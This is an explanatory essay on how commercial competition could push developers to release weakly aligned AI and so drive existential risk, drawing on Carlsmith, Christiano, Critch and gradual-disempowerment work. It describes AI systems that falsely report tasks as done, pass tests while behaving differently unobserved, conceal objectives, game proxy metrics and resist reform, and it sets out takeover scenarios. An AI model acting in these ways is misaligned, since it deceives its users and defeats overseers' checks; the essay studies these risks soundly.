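# Competitive pressure to deploy weakly aligned AI systems as a driver of existential risk

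## The claim and the terms it uses

Competitive pressure to deploy weakly aligned AI systems is one of several proposed causes of existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or its whole future. Companies that build AI compete for customers, investment, staff and technical leadership. A company that spends longer than its rivals on making a system behave as people intend may lose some of each. According to the argument, companies therefore release useful but unreliable systems, people come to depend on them, and eventually a slow build-up of faults or a sudden failure causes damage that humanity cannot recover from.

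Competitive pressure is the loss a company expects if it is slower or more cautious than a rival. Suppose a company has built an assistant that answers email, books travel and pays invoices. It is good enough to sell, but it sometimes reports a task as finished when it isn't. The engineers want three months to fix this, and a rival will launch a similar assistant in two weeks. If the company releases now, most customers will be pleased and a few will miss a flight or a payment. If it waits, customers who sign up with the rival may never come back. The rival may have a similar fault and face the same deadline. This pressure is ordinary, and it arises even though nobody in the example wants a bad product. Nothing in the example threatens humanity, and the argument that such pressure could lead to an existential catastrophe requires several more steps, all of them open to dispute.

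### Alignment, and why tests can miss a lack of it

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody tested. It differs from skill. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, an analysis written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a system whose designer wants it to make money on the stock market. If it loses money because it misjudged a share price, it is incompetent but not misaligned. It would be misaligned if it competently pursued something its designer did not want. Carlsmith compares the first case to an employee who gives a bad presentation and the second to one who steals from the company. He admits that the line is not always easy to draw. The assistant above is hard to classify because it may simply lose track of its tasks, or its training may have rewarded reports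 that sound complete.

Researchers use "alignment" for different aims. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) separates the aim of preventing an AI takeover from the aim of making systems socially judicious, and points out that the two can conflict. Better social judgement may require a more competent system, and competence is what worries people who fear a takeover. A company can therefore make progress on one aim without making any on the other.

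A weakly aligned system is useful enough to sell, but its behaviour matches people's intentions only in part, or only while somebody can easily check it. Carlsmith is concerned with systems that behave well enough, often enough, to look attractive. He argues that if developers cannot stop house-cleaning robots from killing cats, nobody is likely to make money from the robots.

Such systems can result from the way developers train language models. In the first stage, a developer feeds vast amounts of text into a large network of adjustable numbers and gradually changes the numbers so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. The network acquires a great deal of knowledge this way, but no particular tendency to help anyone. Carlsmith mentions GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. It seemed to contain plenty of basic medical knowledge that users had trouble getting out of it,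 partly because OpenAI had trained it to continue text rather than to be useful. Developers therefore add a second stage, in which people, or other models in their place, judge the network's answers, and the developer adjusts the numbers to make the preferred kinds of answers more likely.

Both stages of training favour whatever produced good scores on the examples the developer happened to use, and neither writes an intention into the system. Behaviour in other situations depends on how the network generalises from those examples. Judges also reward what looks right to them, and a confident report that a job is finished can look the same whether or not it is true.

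The problem is worse if a system comes to behave differently when it is being tested. Carlsmith retells a case from simulated evolution in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast his digital organisms copied themselves. His program measured each mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment and deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent. Organisms evolved that stopped copying in the test environment but continued outside it. Ofria then randomised the test's inputs to make it harder to recognise. The organisms that spread next performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. These were very simple programs, and they don't show how often a language model behaves like this. But deleting the organisms that failed the test was enough to produce ones that passed it and still copied quickly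 outside it, without any need for cunning.

### Deployment, the alignment tax and existential catastrophe

Deployment means putting a system to real use. Carlsmith places it at the point where a system leaves testing and gains influence in the world, even if that influence comes through people who follow its advice, and he notes that this point is often blurred. A company deploys a system when it sells access to customers, but also when it relies on the system itself, for instance to write its code or run its research, which it can do before any customer has seen the product. Companies face competitive pressure to use AI internally too. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the AI developer's filing to sell shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not manage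 this.

The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance that comes with making a system better aligned. In the example, it is the three-month delay. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a burden of computing and time that slows development. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which is about making AI systems respect the law, uses the term for technical, financial and procedural burdens, but also allows for an "alignment subsidy", where the better-aligned system also performs better. GPT-3 is a possible example, since a model that tries to answer the question is worth more than one that merely continues the text. Much of the dispute about competition is over which faults impose a tax when fixed and which bring a subsidy. A company has a commercial reason to fix a fault that annoys its customers, but much less reason to spend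 three months fixing one they cannot see.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, including permanent loss of control over the future. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, as catastrophic but not existential, because recovery was possible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three endpoints: extinction, a collapse of civilisation that survivors can never reverse, and a lasting loss of human influence over civilisation's direction. People could be alive and even prosperous after losing that influence. The paper adds that handing decisions to machines does not count as such a loss as long as people can realistically take the decisions back.

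### The argument in five steps

With these terms the argument comes down to five claims, each of which could turn out to be false.

1. Aligning a system well costs time or performance. This fails wherever better alignment also makes a better product. Training experiments bear on it, as do developers' own accounts of why they delayed a release.
2. Rivals who skip the cost gain by doing so. They may not, because customers and courts can punish a faulty product. Mathematical models work out when skimping pays, while the history of other industries and the market's reaction to faulty AI products give some idea of whether those conditions hold.
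3. Developers therefore release poorly aligned systems, and people rely on them. A developer might still hold back from conscience or fear of liability, or because a common rule binds every competitor at once and waiting costs none of them its place. The evidence is in companies' safety rules, their release decisions and their attempts at joint restraint.
4. The faults of these systems build up gradually or break out suddenly. The alternative is that engineers find and mend them as they appear, which is how most software improves. Conceptual argument carries most of the weight here, though experiments and real incidents can exhibit parts of the process on a small scale.
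5. People cannot undo the damage. This fails if enough of society can keep going without the systems, or can replace them. Nobody can test it in advance. There are arguments, and there are estimates by experts who have much the same arguments to go on.

Breaking the case up like this has precedents. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) similarly turned Carlsmith's premises into narrower claims to compare with evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that the steps need separating because support for one does not carry over to the rest. For instance, a well-documented example of a company rushing out a faulty chatbot supports the claim about release but not the claim about permanence.

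The full chain is also less likely than any single step in it. Someone who gives each of the five steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about 33%. At 50% a step, the chance falls to about 3%. These numbers are illustrative, and they treat a release as a single event. In practice, every developer faces the choice again with each new model, so a step that doesn't hold for one model may hold for a later one.

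### Where the argument comes from

The formal version of the claim dates from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models teams that can finish first by skimping on safety. In that model the winner builds one decisive machine. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) instead places the danger in an economy full of AI systems and describes two scenarios, a slow decline and a sudden breakdown. Christiano did not present them as a forecast, and wrote in the discussion under the essay that in his median outcome people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carlsmith's 2021 analysis has six premises, including that misaligned systems which are still attractive to deploy will be much easier to build than aligned ones. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) treats competition as a separate category, "AI race",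 alongside malicious use, organisational failure and "rogue AIs". The category covers pressures that lead people to deploy unsafe systems although this is in nobody's interest.

On the corporate side, Hendrycks and colleagues, writing for the non-profit Center for AI Safety, argue that careful companies are slower and lose ground to competitors, so commercial pressure leads even companies that want to be careful to take less care. They point to OpenAI, which began as a non-profit in 2015 and adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 when it needed capital to keep up with better-funded rivals. Some of its safety-minded staff left to found Anthropic, which also decided that it had to sell products.

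The claim also has an evolutionary version, which holds that natural selection operates wherever things vary, pass on their traits and spread at different rates. AI systems meet all three conditions, since developers build new models from successful old ones and imitate those of their rivals. A system that must never break the law has fewer options than one that only has to avoid getting caught, so the second may spread further under competition. This depends on buyers and regulators failing to notice the difference, which is the assumption most in need of evidence. The company histories show that competition changed how these firms were organised and financed, but they do not measure any loss of safety.

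Hendrycks and colleagues also call a failure to stop AI races the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. They offer this as their own view, without a calculation, and they include military races between states as well as commercial ones, so only part of the claim can count towards the case about companies. Grey and Segerie instead call competition a "risk amplifier", which makes misuse, misalignment and social disruption more likely but is not a separate source of harm. That fits the five-step argument better, because competition explains why a weakly aligned system is deployed, but the harm still has to come from what the system does.

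### The market in late 2026

The main competitors are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, followed by Meta and the makers of cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The leaders are close enough for the advantage to shift within months. In June Fortune (2026) described Anthropic as having gained an advantage over OpenAI, but by October Mowshowitz wrote that it had struggled against OpenAI over the summer, in part because customers disliked several of its models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Mowshowitz puts its third quarter alone at $16.8 billion, growth he still calls disappointing. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to list their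 shares at valuations of several trillion dollars, and cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of more than $7 trillion in spending on AI over five years. Anthropic's filing warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic is in no danger of running out of cash soon, since it holds $131 billion by Mowshowitz's count. But it has also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, which it can pay for only if customers keep choosing its models over those of its rivals.

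## Why a developer might release a system it knows is poorly aligned

A developer that knows its system is poorly aligned seldom knows that it will cause a catastrophe, so the fact that its leaders would die in a human extinction along with everyone else may not stop them from releasing it. The developer may know that the system sometimes misreports its own work, and think it slightly possible that the same tendency would do great harm if the system had more power. Carlsmith lists several reasons to go ahead anyway: the system could earn money for years before it does anything seriously wrong, and the company may expect to contain any misbehaviour or believe that it will occur only in rare circumstances. Whether the release then looks worthwhile depends on whether the company counts other people's losses as well as its own.

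### A small loss to the company and a large one to the world

In economics, an externality is a cost of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. A rough calculation shows how large it could be here. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, less than the valuations at which OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to list, and that releasing a system now, instead of after more work, adds one percentage point to the probability of human extinction. Extinction would wipe out the company, so the extra risk costs its shareholders $10 billion in expectation. It would also kill about eight billion people. At a deliberately low $1 million per life, their deaths would be a loss of $8,000 trillion, so the extra risk adds an expected loss of $80 trillion.

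The world's expected loss is therefore 8,000 times the company's. If early release earns more than $10 billion in extra profit, the shareholders gain on balance. These figures are illustrative and leave out the value of future generations. Including it would widen the gap.

AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, applies the same reasoning to individuals, including people who care a good deal about humanity. In one example, a client can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or an AI lawyer for $100. The client believes that AI lawyers are gradually taking resources out of human control and doesn't want this to happen. But using an AI lawyer for one more case would make almost no difference to how much humans lose, so the client isn't willing to pay $9,900 more for a human lawyer.

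The other example is someone who must either deploy the largest model yet or try to call the project off. They think there is a 1% chance that this model is the dangerous one. They value humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as their own career, so a 1% risk to humanity matters less to them than losing a tenth of their career. Calling off the project would set their career back by more than that. If it would end their career, they would have to value humanity's future a hundred times as much as their career before stopping made sense.

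The people in charge of a developer have their own lives at stake too. A reader made this point in a comment on *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by a free-market economist who thinks markets are steering humanity towards uncontrollable AI. The reader argued that a worker who quits may change nothing, but a chief executive decides where the money goes, so one who values survival and expects disaster seems to have every reason to stop. Carlsmith agrees that AI developers are more exposed to the harm they cause than carbon emitters, who rarely suffer much from their own emissions. But he argues that a single release may add very little to the danger even if many releases together add a lot, and he notes that people have knowingly risked their lives for power, glory and scientific discovery. AI Impacts thinks that in many scenarios the harm would come decades after the decision, which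 may make the threat feel distant.

Some companies can legally consider more than their shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains on its cover pages that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects. This gives its directors legal room to turn down a profitable but dangerous release, but it doesn't specify how much profit they should give up.

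### Whether holding back would change anything

Even a developer that counts everyone's losses may release a poorly aligned system if it expects a rival to do the same. Suppose its system carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and there is a 90% chance that a rival would release an equally risky system in its place. By abstaining, the developer would give up its market and lower the risk only from 10% to 9% (90% of 10%).

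A selfish company's expected loss, already small compared with the world's, shrinks further if a rival would impose most of the risk anyway. A 10% risk would cost the trillion-dollar company $100 billion in expectation, but if its own decision adds only one percentage point, that decision accounts for $10 billion. For a developer that gives full weight to other people's lives, one percentage point is still worth $80 trillion on the earlier figures, so it should hold back unless it thinks its own presence in the market makes the world safer. Replaceability is therefore most persuasive to people who care somewhat about humanity, but less than 8,000 times as much as they care about their company.

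Employees can reason the same way. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* argues that a researcher who refuses to work on more capable AI will simply be replaced, so quitting slows the work by at most the difference in skill between the researcher and the replacement. The paper calls this a true market failure, since the same reasoning could keep everyone working even if they all recognised the danger and would all accept a large loss of wealth to reduce it.

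This arithmetic assumes that the rival's system would replace the developer's own. If the market has room for several products, the rival may well release its system regardless of what the developer does. If the two systems would then fail independently, abstaining cuts the total risk from about 18% to 9%. If both systems have the same flaw because the companies train them in similar ways, a second release adds little risk, and abstaining again lowers the total by only one percentage point. The 90% chance that the rival releases is also partly the developer's own doing, since the rival may be hurrying because of the developer. And if the rival needs another six months to catch up, holding back delays the danger by six months, during which somebody may find the flaw.

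### The most confident developer moves first

Developers will also disagree about how dangerous their systems are, and one may release a dangerous system through an ordinary error of judgement, without being greedy or careless. Carlsmith compares this to the winner's curse, the tendency of auctions to go to whichever bidder has most overestimated the prize. Suppose ten companies have similar systems, all too dangerous to release, and each company has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its own system to be safe enough. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases its system is about 65%. With three companies, it is 27%.

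Developers' errors in judging safety are not independent, because the leading companies hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar tests. If they all share a mistaken belief, the number of developers matters less. Carlsmith suggests that once one developer releases a system, the others might release systems that fail their own standards, as long as these seem safer than what they expect from competitors. If they refuse, the most powerful systems may end up with the least cautious companies.

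He also expects the systems' usefulness to make restraint harder. He imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees far cleverer than humans and keep them in a laboratory, where they work for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees can design vaccines and draw up business strategies, but they have no particular wish to help anyone and would seize power if that brought them more food. In a pandemic there would be enormous pressure to let them design the vaccine, and companies that refused to consult them would fall behind those that did. The analogy illustrates how good results can increase the temptation to use a system without showing that it can be trusted, because the chimpanzees would work equally well in the laboratory whether or not they were safe outside it. It doesn't show that AI systems have the chimpanzees' disposition.

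### What lawsuits and insurance can deter

Carlsmith himself warns against reading too much into this kind of abstract reasoning. Drug companies also gain from being first, yet they have not obviously raced to the bottom on safety. He thinks market forces, regulation and legal liability may have raised the minimum level of safety enough to prevent this.

Liability gives a company a financial reason to prevent harm to others by making it pay for that harm. Weil, a law professor, argues that this directly addresses the main policy problem with advanced AI, which is that developers create risks they do not bear. Developers do have to pay for ordinary harms. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover.

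However, a company can lose only what it has. If damages were $1 million per death, an accident that killed a million people would wipe out a trillion-dollar company, and a second million deaths would add nothing to its loss. Weil uses the same death toll in Noema magazine and concludes that a company has no financial reason to care about harm beyond the amount that would bankrupt it. After an extinction, there would be no claimant, court or company left. According to Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore least effective at deterring the disasters that account for most of the expected harm.

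Insurance might fill part of the gap, because insurers charge for a risk before anything goes wrong and can charge careless companies more. But *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists six conditions for insurers to sell cover, and extinction fails at least two of them, because nobody can estimate both how likely and how severe the loss is, and the largest possible loss has no limit.

Smaller catastrophes also cost more than the insurance industry can pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses about $20 billion as an amount insurers could feasibly cover, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that losses in the low tens of billions would strain private insurers without breaking them. At $1 million a life, $20 billion would cover 20,000 deaths. Nolan reports that Anthropic conceded in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry might lack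 the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), insurers are already pulling back from AI risks.

Weil instead proposes punitive damages for near misses. If an AI system caused $10 million of damage in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, a court would make the developer pay for both the damage and the larger risk it had run. The developer would then pay while it still existed and had money. US courts have never used punitive damages like this, and they would have to estimate how closely a small accident is related to a large one. A developer could also reduce its bill by eliminating the small accidents and leaving the large danger in place. Writing for LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, Weil accepts that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that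 give no such warning. He adds that liability cannot sensibly make the first company pay for the haste its release provokes in others, although that haste is a large part of the effect of competitive pressure.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* agrees that no commercial insurer can cover existential risk, but notes that precautions against smaller catastrophes should also reduce existential risk, to the extent that the two share causes.

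### Faults that customers can see and faults they cannot

Customers also punish bad products, and they can do it faster than courts. They want systems that follow instructions, and the training that turned text predictors like GPT-3 into helpful assistants also made them easier to sell. If all alignment work made systems easier to sell, competition would make AI safer, and the five-step argument would fail at its first step. How much alignment work helps sales depends largely on when the faults it would fix become visible.

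Customers quickly notice some faults, such as an assistant that repeatedly books flights for the wrong day. They complain or leave, and the first company to fix the problem wins business from the others. In these cases the alignment tax is negative, meaning the fix earns the developer more than it costs, so the developer has reason to make it even without an ethical motive.

Other faults take months to show. An AI assistant may write software that passes its tests but is very hard to maintain, or agree with its user's plans so readily that a bad one goes ahead. By the time customers find out, they have built their work around the product, and they may blame the plan instead of the assistant. The developer still loses business over such a fault, but the loss comes late and doesn't closely reflect how serious the fault is. A company that needs revenue this quarter may accept that risk and release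 the system.

Some faults stay hidden until the stakes are high. Suppose an AI assistant behaves well whenever anyone can check, but would divert money if it ever controlled a large enough account unobserved. One company spends a year finding and removing this tendency, while a rival skips that work and starts selling a year earlier. The two products have identical records, so customers have no reason to pay more for the repaired one. Every month without trouble also gives them grounds to hand over more accounts. They can switch products once the fault appears, but that is little help if the damage is permanent.

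If a test exposed a hidden fault, the market could reward the company that removed it. The market's incentive to fix such faults therefore depends on the quality of testing, which may get worse. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Removing the visible faults might also remove the hidden ones, if a model that learns to be honest where people can check is honest elsewhere too, but the model might equally learn to be honest only where people can check.

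In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) asks how far prices alone could restrain misaligned systems. In his economic model, each firm's AI agent divides its computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem. The agent's objective includes both its score on that task and the firm's profit. If agents everywhere divert more capacity, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful AI work then becomes more profitable, which draws the agents back towards useful work.

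But in the model, diversion also makes an economy-wide loss more likely. Such a loss would cut profits but leave the agents' scores untouched, so as it becomes more likely, useful work becomes less attractive to the agents and the restraint weakens. Investors treat the probability of this loss as fixed because none of them can change it much alone. The economy can then settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. When Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible numbers, their central estimates put the economy at the low level, with the shared risk adding little for now.

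This is mildly reassuring about everyday misbehaviour, but less so about hidden faults. The restraint works only on agents that value the firm's profit, and the shared loss in the model destroys part of a year's output rather than the economy itself. Pinter also finds that people do not necessarily benefit if every firm simply spends more on checking its agents. They can benefit if firms jointly shift a little money from AI capacity to checking, but no firm can arrange this alone.

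### Whether rushing pays the developer

In a 2023 essay for TIME, Katja Grace argues that competition between AI developers is not an arms race, because somebody can win an ordinary arms race, whereas with AI the winner may be the AI. She compares developers to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person reasons that he can sprint more safely than Bob, who might be about to sprint. Even a selfish person may do best by going slowly, depending on how much safer that is, how bad it is to come second, and how the others respond.

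Suppose rushing earns the trillion-dollar company in the earlier example an extra $50 billion. Each percentage point of extinction risk costs it an expected $10 billion, so rushing loses it money once the added risk exceeds five points. A developer that believed the danger was that large would be foolish to hurry, whatever its rivals did, unless they would create most of the risk anyway. The world loses from rushing at a much lower level of added risk, about 0.06 points, even if the public gains $5 trillion from having the product early, a hundred times the company's own gain. If the added risk is between 0.06 and five points, a selfish developer that calculates correctly will rush, even though this leaves everyone else worse off.

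Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, go further than Grace and argue that racing to build human-level AI is in no actor's interest, including the likely winner's. They accept that racing might make sense against an opponent who was certain to race, but think such certainty is implausible because one side's conduct influences the other's. Their argument is mainly about powerful states, and relies partly on the claim that the winner may not gain lasting domination over the losers. That part applies poorly to companies, which can profit from coming first without dominating anyone.

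Developers may also race when it is not in their interest. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, suggests they may be like cities that drag wooden horses through their own gates for fear that an enemy will get one first, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A mistaken race is as dangerous as a rational one, but better information might stop a developer that has misjudged its own interest. Stopping one that has judged it correctly will take a penalty or a common rule.

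Anthropic has delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI, according to Sellers' *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (30 November 2026). So a leading company can slow down while competing. But a month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that it would not pace its development alone, apart from admitting outside evaluators. The company also warned investors that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). A developer that wants to be careful but doesn't want to be the only one would be likely to ask for mandatory checks.

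### Whether reckless developers can keep up

One reason for optimism is that the companies most willing to release a dangerous system may be the least able to build one. Carlsmith finds this somewhat plausible, since more responsible developers may also have better access to money and talent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that nobody can safely build superhuman AI with present methods, reject the idea that the most reckless companies will be the most incompetent. They argue that cutting corners often makes a company more competitive. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website for their book, cites Volkswagen and Boeing, which remained giants of their industries after their scandals, and Elon Musk's company xAI, which won a US defence contract while its chatbot was still making headlines for calling itself Hitler. These are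 hand-picked survivors, and companies that cut corners and went bankrupt are harder to remember. But the argument only requires some reckless companies to stay near the front, even if recklessness isn't an advantage on average.

The optimistic view that competence and alignment go together seems to hold for faults that customers notice quickly. A company that cannot get its model to follow instructions will not have a powerful product to sell. But a company can build an excellent product without putting in the time and skill needed to find a fault that no customer will notice for years.

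## The gradual route: losing what people value step by step

Faults that nobody notices for years could add up to a catastrophe without causing a visible accident. Paul Christiano, who used to run OpenAI's language-model alignment team, describes how this could happen in Part I of *What failure looks like*. In his scenario, AI systems keep getting better at producing results that people can measure, while people slowly lose the ability to steer towards things they value but cannot measure.

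### How a proxy could replace the goal

Trial and error works well when success is quick and easy to measure. In Christiano's example, a campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep whatever works. Helping Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice is much harder, because the answer depends on whether her election would lead to the kind of society he wants, and nobody can learn that through repeated trials. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between what people can achieve on goals that are easy to measure and on goals that are hard to measure.

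Institutions already rely on proxies, measurable stand-ins for goals that are hard to measure. A company uses profit as a proxy for its value to customers, and a police force uses reported crime as a proxy for safety. Christiano mentions the police case only briefly, but invented numbers can illustrate how it might develop.

Suppose a city has 10,000 burglaries a year and victims report 60% of them, so the police record 6,000. The city buys an AI system to reduce the recorded number. At first the system sends patrols to the right streets, burglaries fall, and reports fall with them.

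Later the easy gains run out. The system also runs the police website and answers the telephone, and it tries variations there. Reports fall when the online form is longer and when a sympathetic voice on the phone explains that the police rarely recover stolen goods. If only 45% of victims now report, 10,000 burglaries produce 4,500 reports. To reach that figure by reducing crime, the system would have to prevent a quarter of all burglaries. Its training kept whatever lowered the number of reports, so it learned to discourage victims without being told to and without needing any intention to deceive.

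Somebody notices the problem, and for a while repairs work. The council bans the long form and starts an annual survey that asks residents about burglaries and how safe they feel. But the survey result becomes another target, and the system finds messages that make residents feel safe. After many rounds of repairs, no official can follow how all the measures and restrictions interact. The council buys an auditing system, which its supplier improves according to how satisfied officials are with its reports. The auditing system may then learn to satisfy officials without reporting what is wrong. Christiano expects that millions of such systems will eventually oppose large-scale attempts at reform, because reform would lower their scores.

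The city's residents may never agree that something has gone wrong. They might vaguely sense it, but the figures look good and many things really have improved. Christiano thinks educated people would sincerely disagree about whether the situation was good or bad, partly because people would be getting richer for a while.

The hardest step to accept is that repairs would fail. Insurers would still see burglary claims and neighbours would still talk to each other, so the city would have evidence from outside the system. For the decline to continue, AI systems with their own proxies would have to take over most of these sources of evidence too, or people would have to stop trusting the sources. Christiano predicts this but gives no evidence that it would happen.

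### What competition adds

A monopoly could drift in the same way, but it could also stop without losing its place to a competitor. Suppose two companies offer policing systems to a city with 10,000 burglaries, 60% of which are reported. The first company's system prevents 1,000 burglaries and doesn't change the reporting rate, so the police record 5,400. Its rival's system prevents none but lowers the reporting rate to 45%, so the police record 4,500. A city that compares these figures will choose the rival. The first company must then lower reporting too or lose the contract.

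If a mayor realizes the figures are misleading and cancels the system, she ends the manipulation but also loses the useful patrol planning, and her city will look more dangerous than its neighbours. Christiano applies this reasoning to countries. Some might "really put on the brakes", but they would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. They would also look less prosperous, because the systems are good at creating the appearance of prosperity.

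Competition also gives the honest supplier a reason to expose its rival's trick, and a good independent survey might be enough to expose it. But Christiano worries about goals that no survey can measure.

### Critch's automated companies

The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story that ends in human extinction, although nobody intends it. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), technology companies start selling software that can do most of a manager's job. Businesses that use it decide and negotiate faster, and the others fall behind. The most automated businesses, in fields such as construction and utilities, increasingly trade with each other. Once they have robotic factories, they no longer need any company outside their network, which Critch calls a "production web".

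At first, people benefit from very cheap goods, and workers who lose their jobs get generous retirement packages. But nobody can read the software's real objectives, which are encoded in huge networks of numbers trained for productive business practices. Even board members cannot tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Lawsuits fail because it is hard to show that an abundance of cheap goods has harmed consumers. By the time everyone agrees there is a problem, people depend on the companies for their basic needs and cannot stop them. The companies keep producing until they have used up or destroyed resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

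Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but some countries loosen their rules to attract business. Their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose importance. All the versions end the same way because each includes competitive pressure to produce. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant: if one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person hurries to catch up. He concludes that correcting one AI system or shutting one company may not be enough, and that people may need to reduce the competitive pressure itself.

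Critch wrote all the versions, so their common ending illustrates his idea but is not evidence for it. He also has to explain why companies would act against their own shareholders, who also need oxygen. He says training gave the software objectives that no owner chose. Weak alignment is therefore essential to the story, and competition explains why companies keep using the software.

### Losing influence when every system obeys

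*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, drops that requirement. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people's labour, taxes and consent. When a government neglects schools and hospitals, workers become less productive and there is less income to tax. If the neglect goes far enough, people strike or revolt. AI could do the work and generate the taxes instead, and the government would then lose much less by neglecting its citizens.

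Suppose a state gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. If bad policies drive a tenth of its workers abroad, it loses about 8% of its revenue. If AI companies later supply most of the revenue and taxes on wages only 10%, losing a tenth of its workers would cost the state about 1%. A threat to leave by the AI companies would be far more serious, so officials would have good reason to listen to the companies first.

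According to Jedlička's sociological critique, *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), the paper describes a similar loss in culture and politics. AI-generated material could increasingly shape people's culture and exploit their psychological weaknesses. AI could also run an efficient bureaucracy that leaves citizens little say in decisions.

Every system here may do exactly what its owner wants, whereas the systems in Christiano's story pursue the wrong things. An employer that replaces its staff gets the savings it hoped for, and the treasury's software collects the right taxes. The loss comes from the combined effect of many such choices. According to the summary of Rob Wiblin's podcast interview with David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, competition could create a race to the bottom even if everyone's personal AI were perfectly aligned with them. If so, competition to deploy AI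 could be disastrous even after engineers had solved alignment, and better testing before release would not prevent it. The paper therefore gives only limited support to the narrower claim that weakly aligned systems are the danger.

Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doubts that the link between taxes and representation is so important. He thinks ordinary people already have little influence, and that what they have depends on their ability to strike, rebel or vote if a government ignores them. But AI may weaken these powers too. A strike achieves little if nobody needs the strikers' work, and an automated police force could make rebellion hopeless. Votes would still matter as long as officials, and the systems working for them, respected the result.

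### Whether owners and voters would really lose control

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages but denies that this would cause humanity to lose economic power. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If the systems do earn money, governments can take more than half of it in tax and give that to people. Competition also does not obviously favour AI systems that own wealth, because a human owner can tell an AI to make as much money as possible, let it work without interruption, and then decide how to spend the profits.

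Davidson expects power to become extremely concentrated among a few owners and officials. He guesses that all humans losing power even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Concentration would still leave billions of people without power, but it is a different danger from the one in the paper and has different remedies.

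Kulveit replied in the comments that ownership works only while a state enforces it. People who live on dividends or redistributed taxes would depend heavily on a government that no longer needed them. He also pointed out that Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, although the king has little say over the taxes or how they are spent. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power seamlessly. Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, and James II was deposed. The British monarchy shows that a formal title can outlast real control, but not that owners would fail to notice they were losing it.

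Davidson's other main objection is that people could ask AI for advice. If engineers have solved alignment, the heads of the leading governments and AI companies can have truthful, superhuman advisers who warn them that their present course will cost them their power. These leaders are few enough that they could probably agree to change course.

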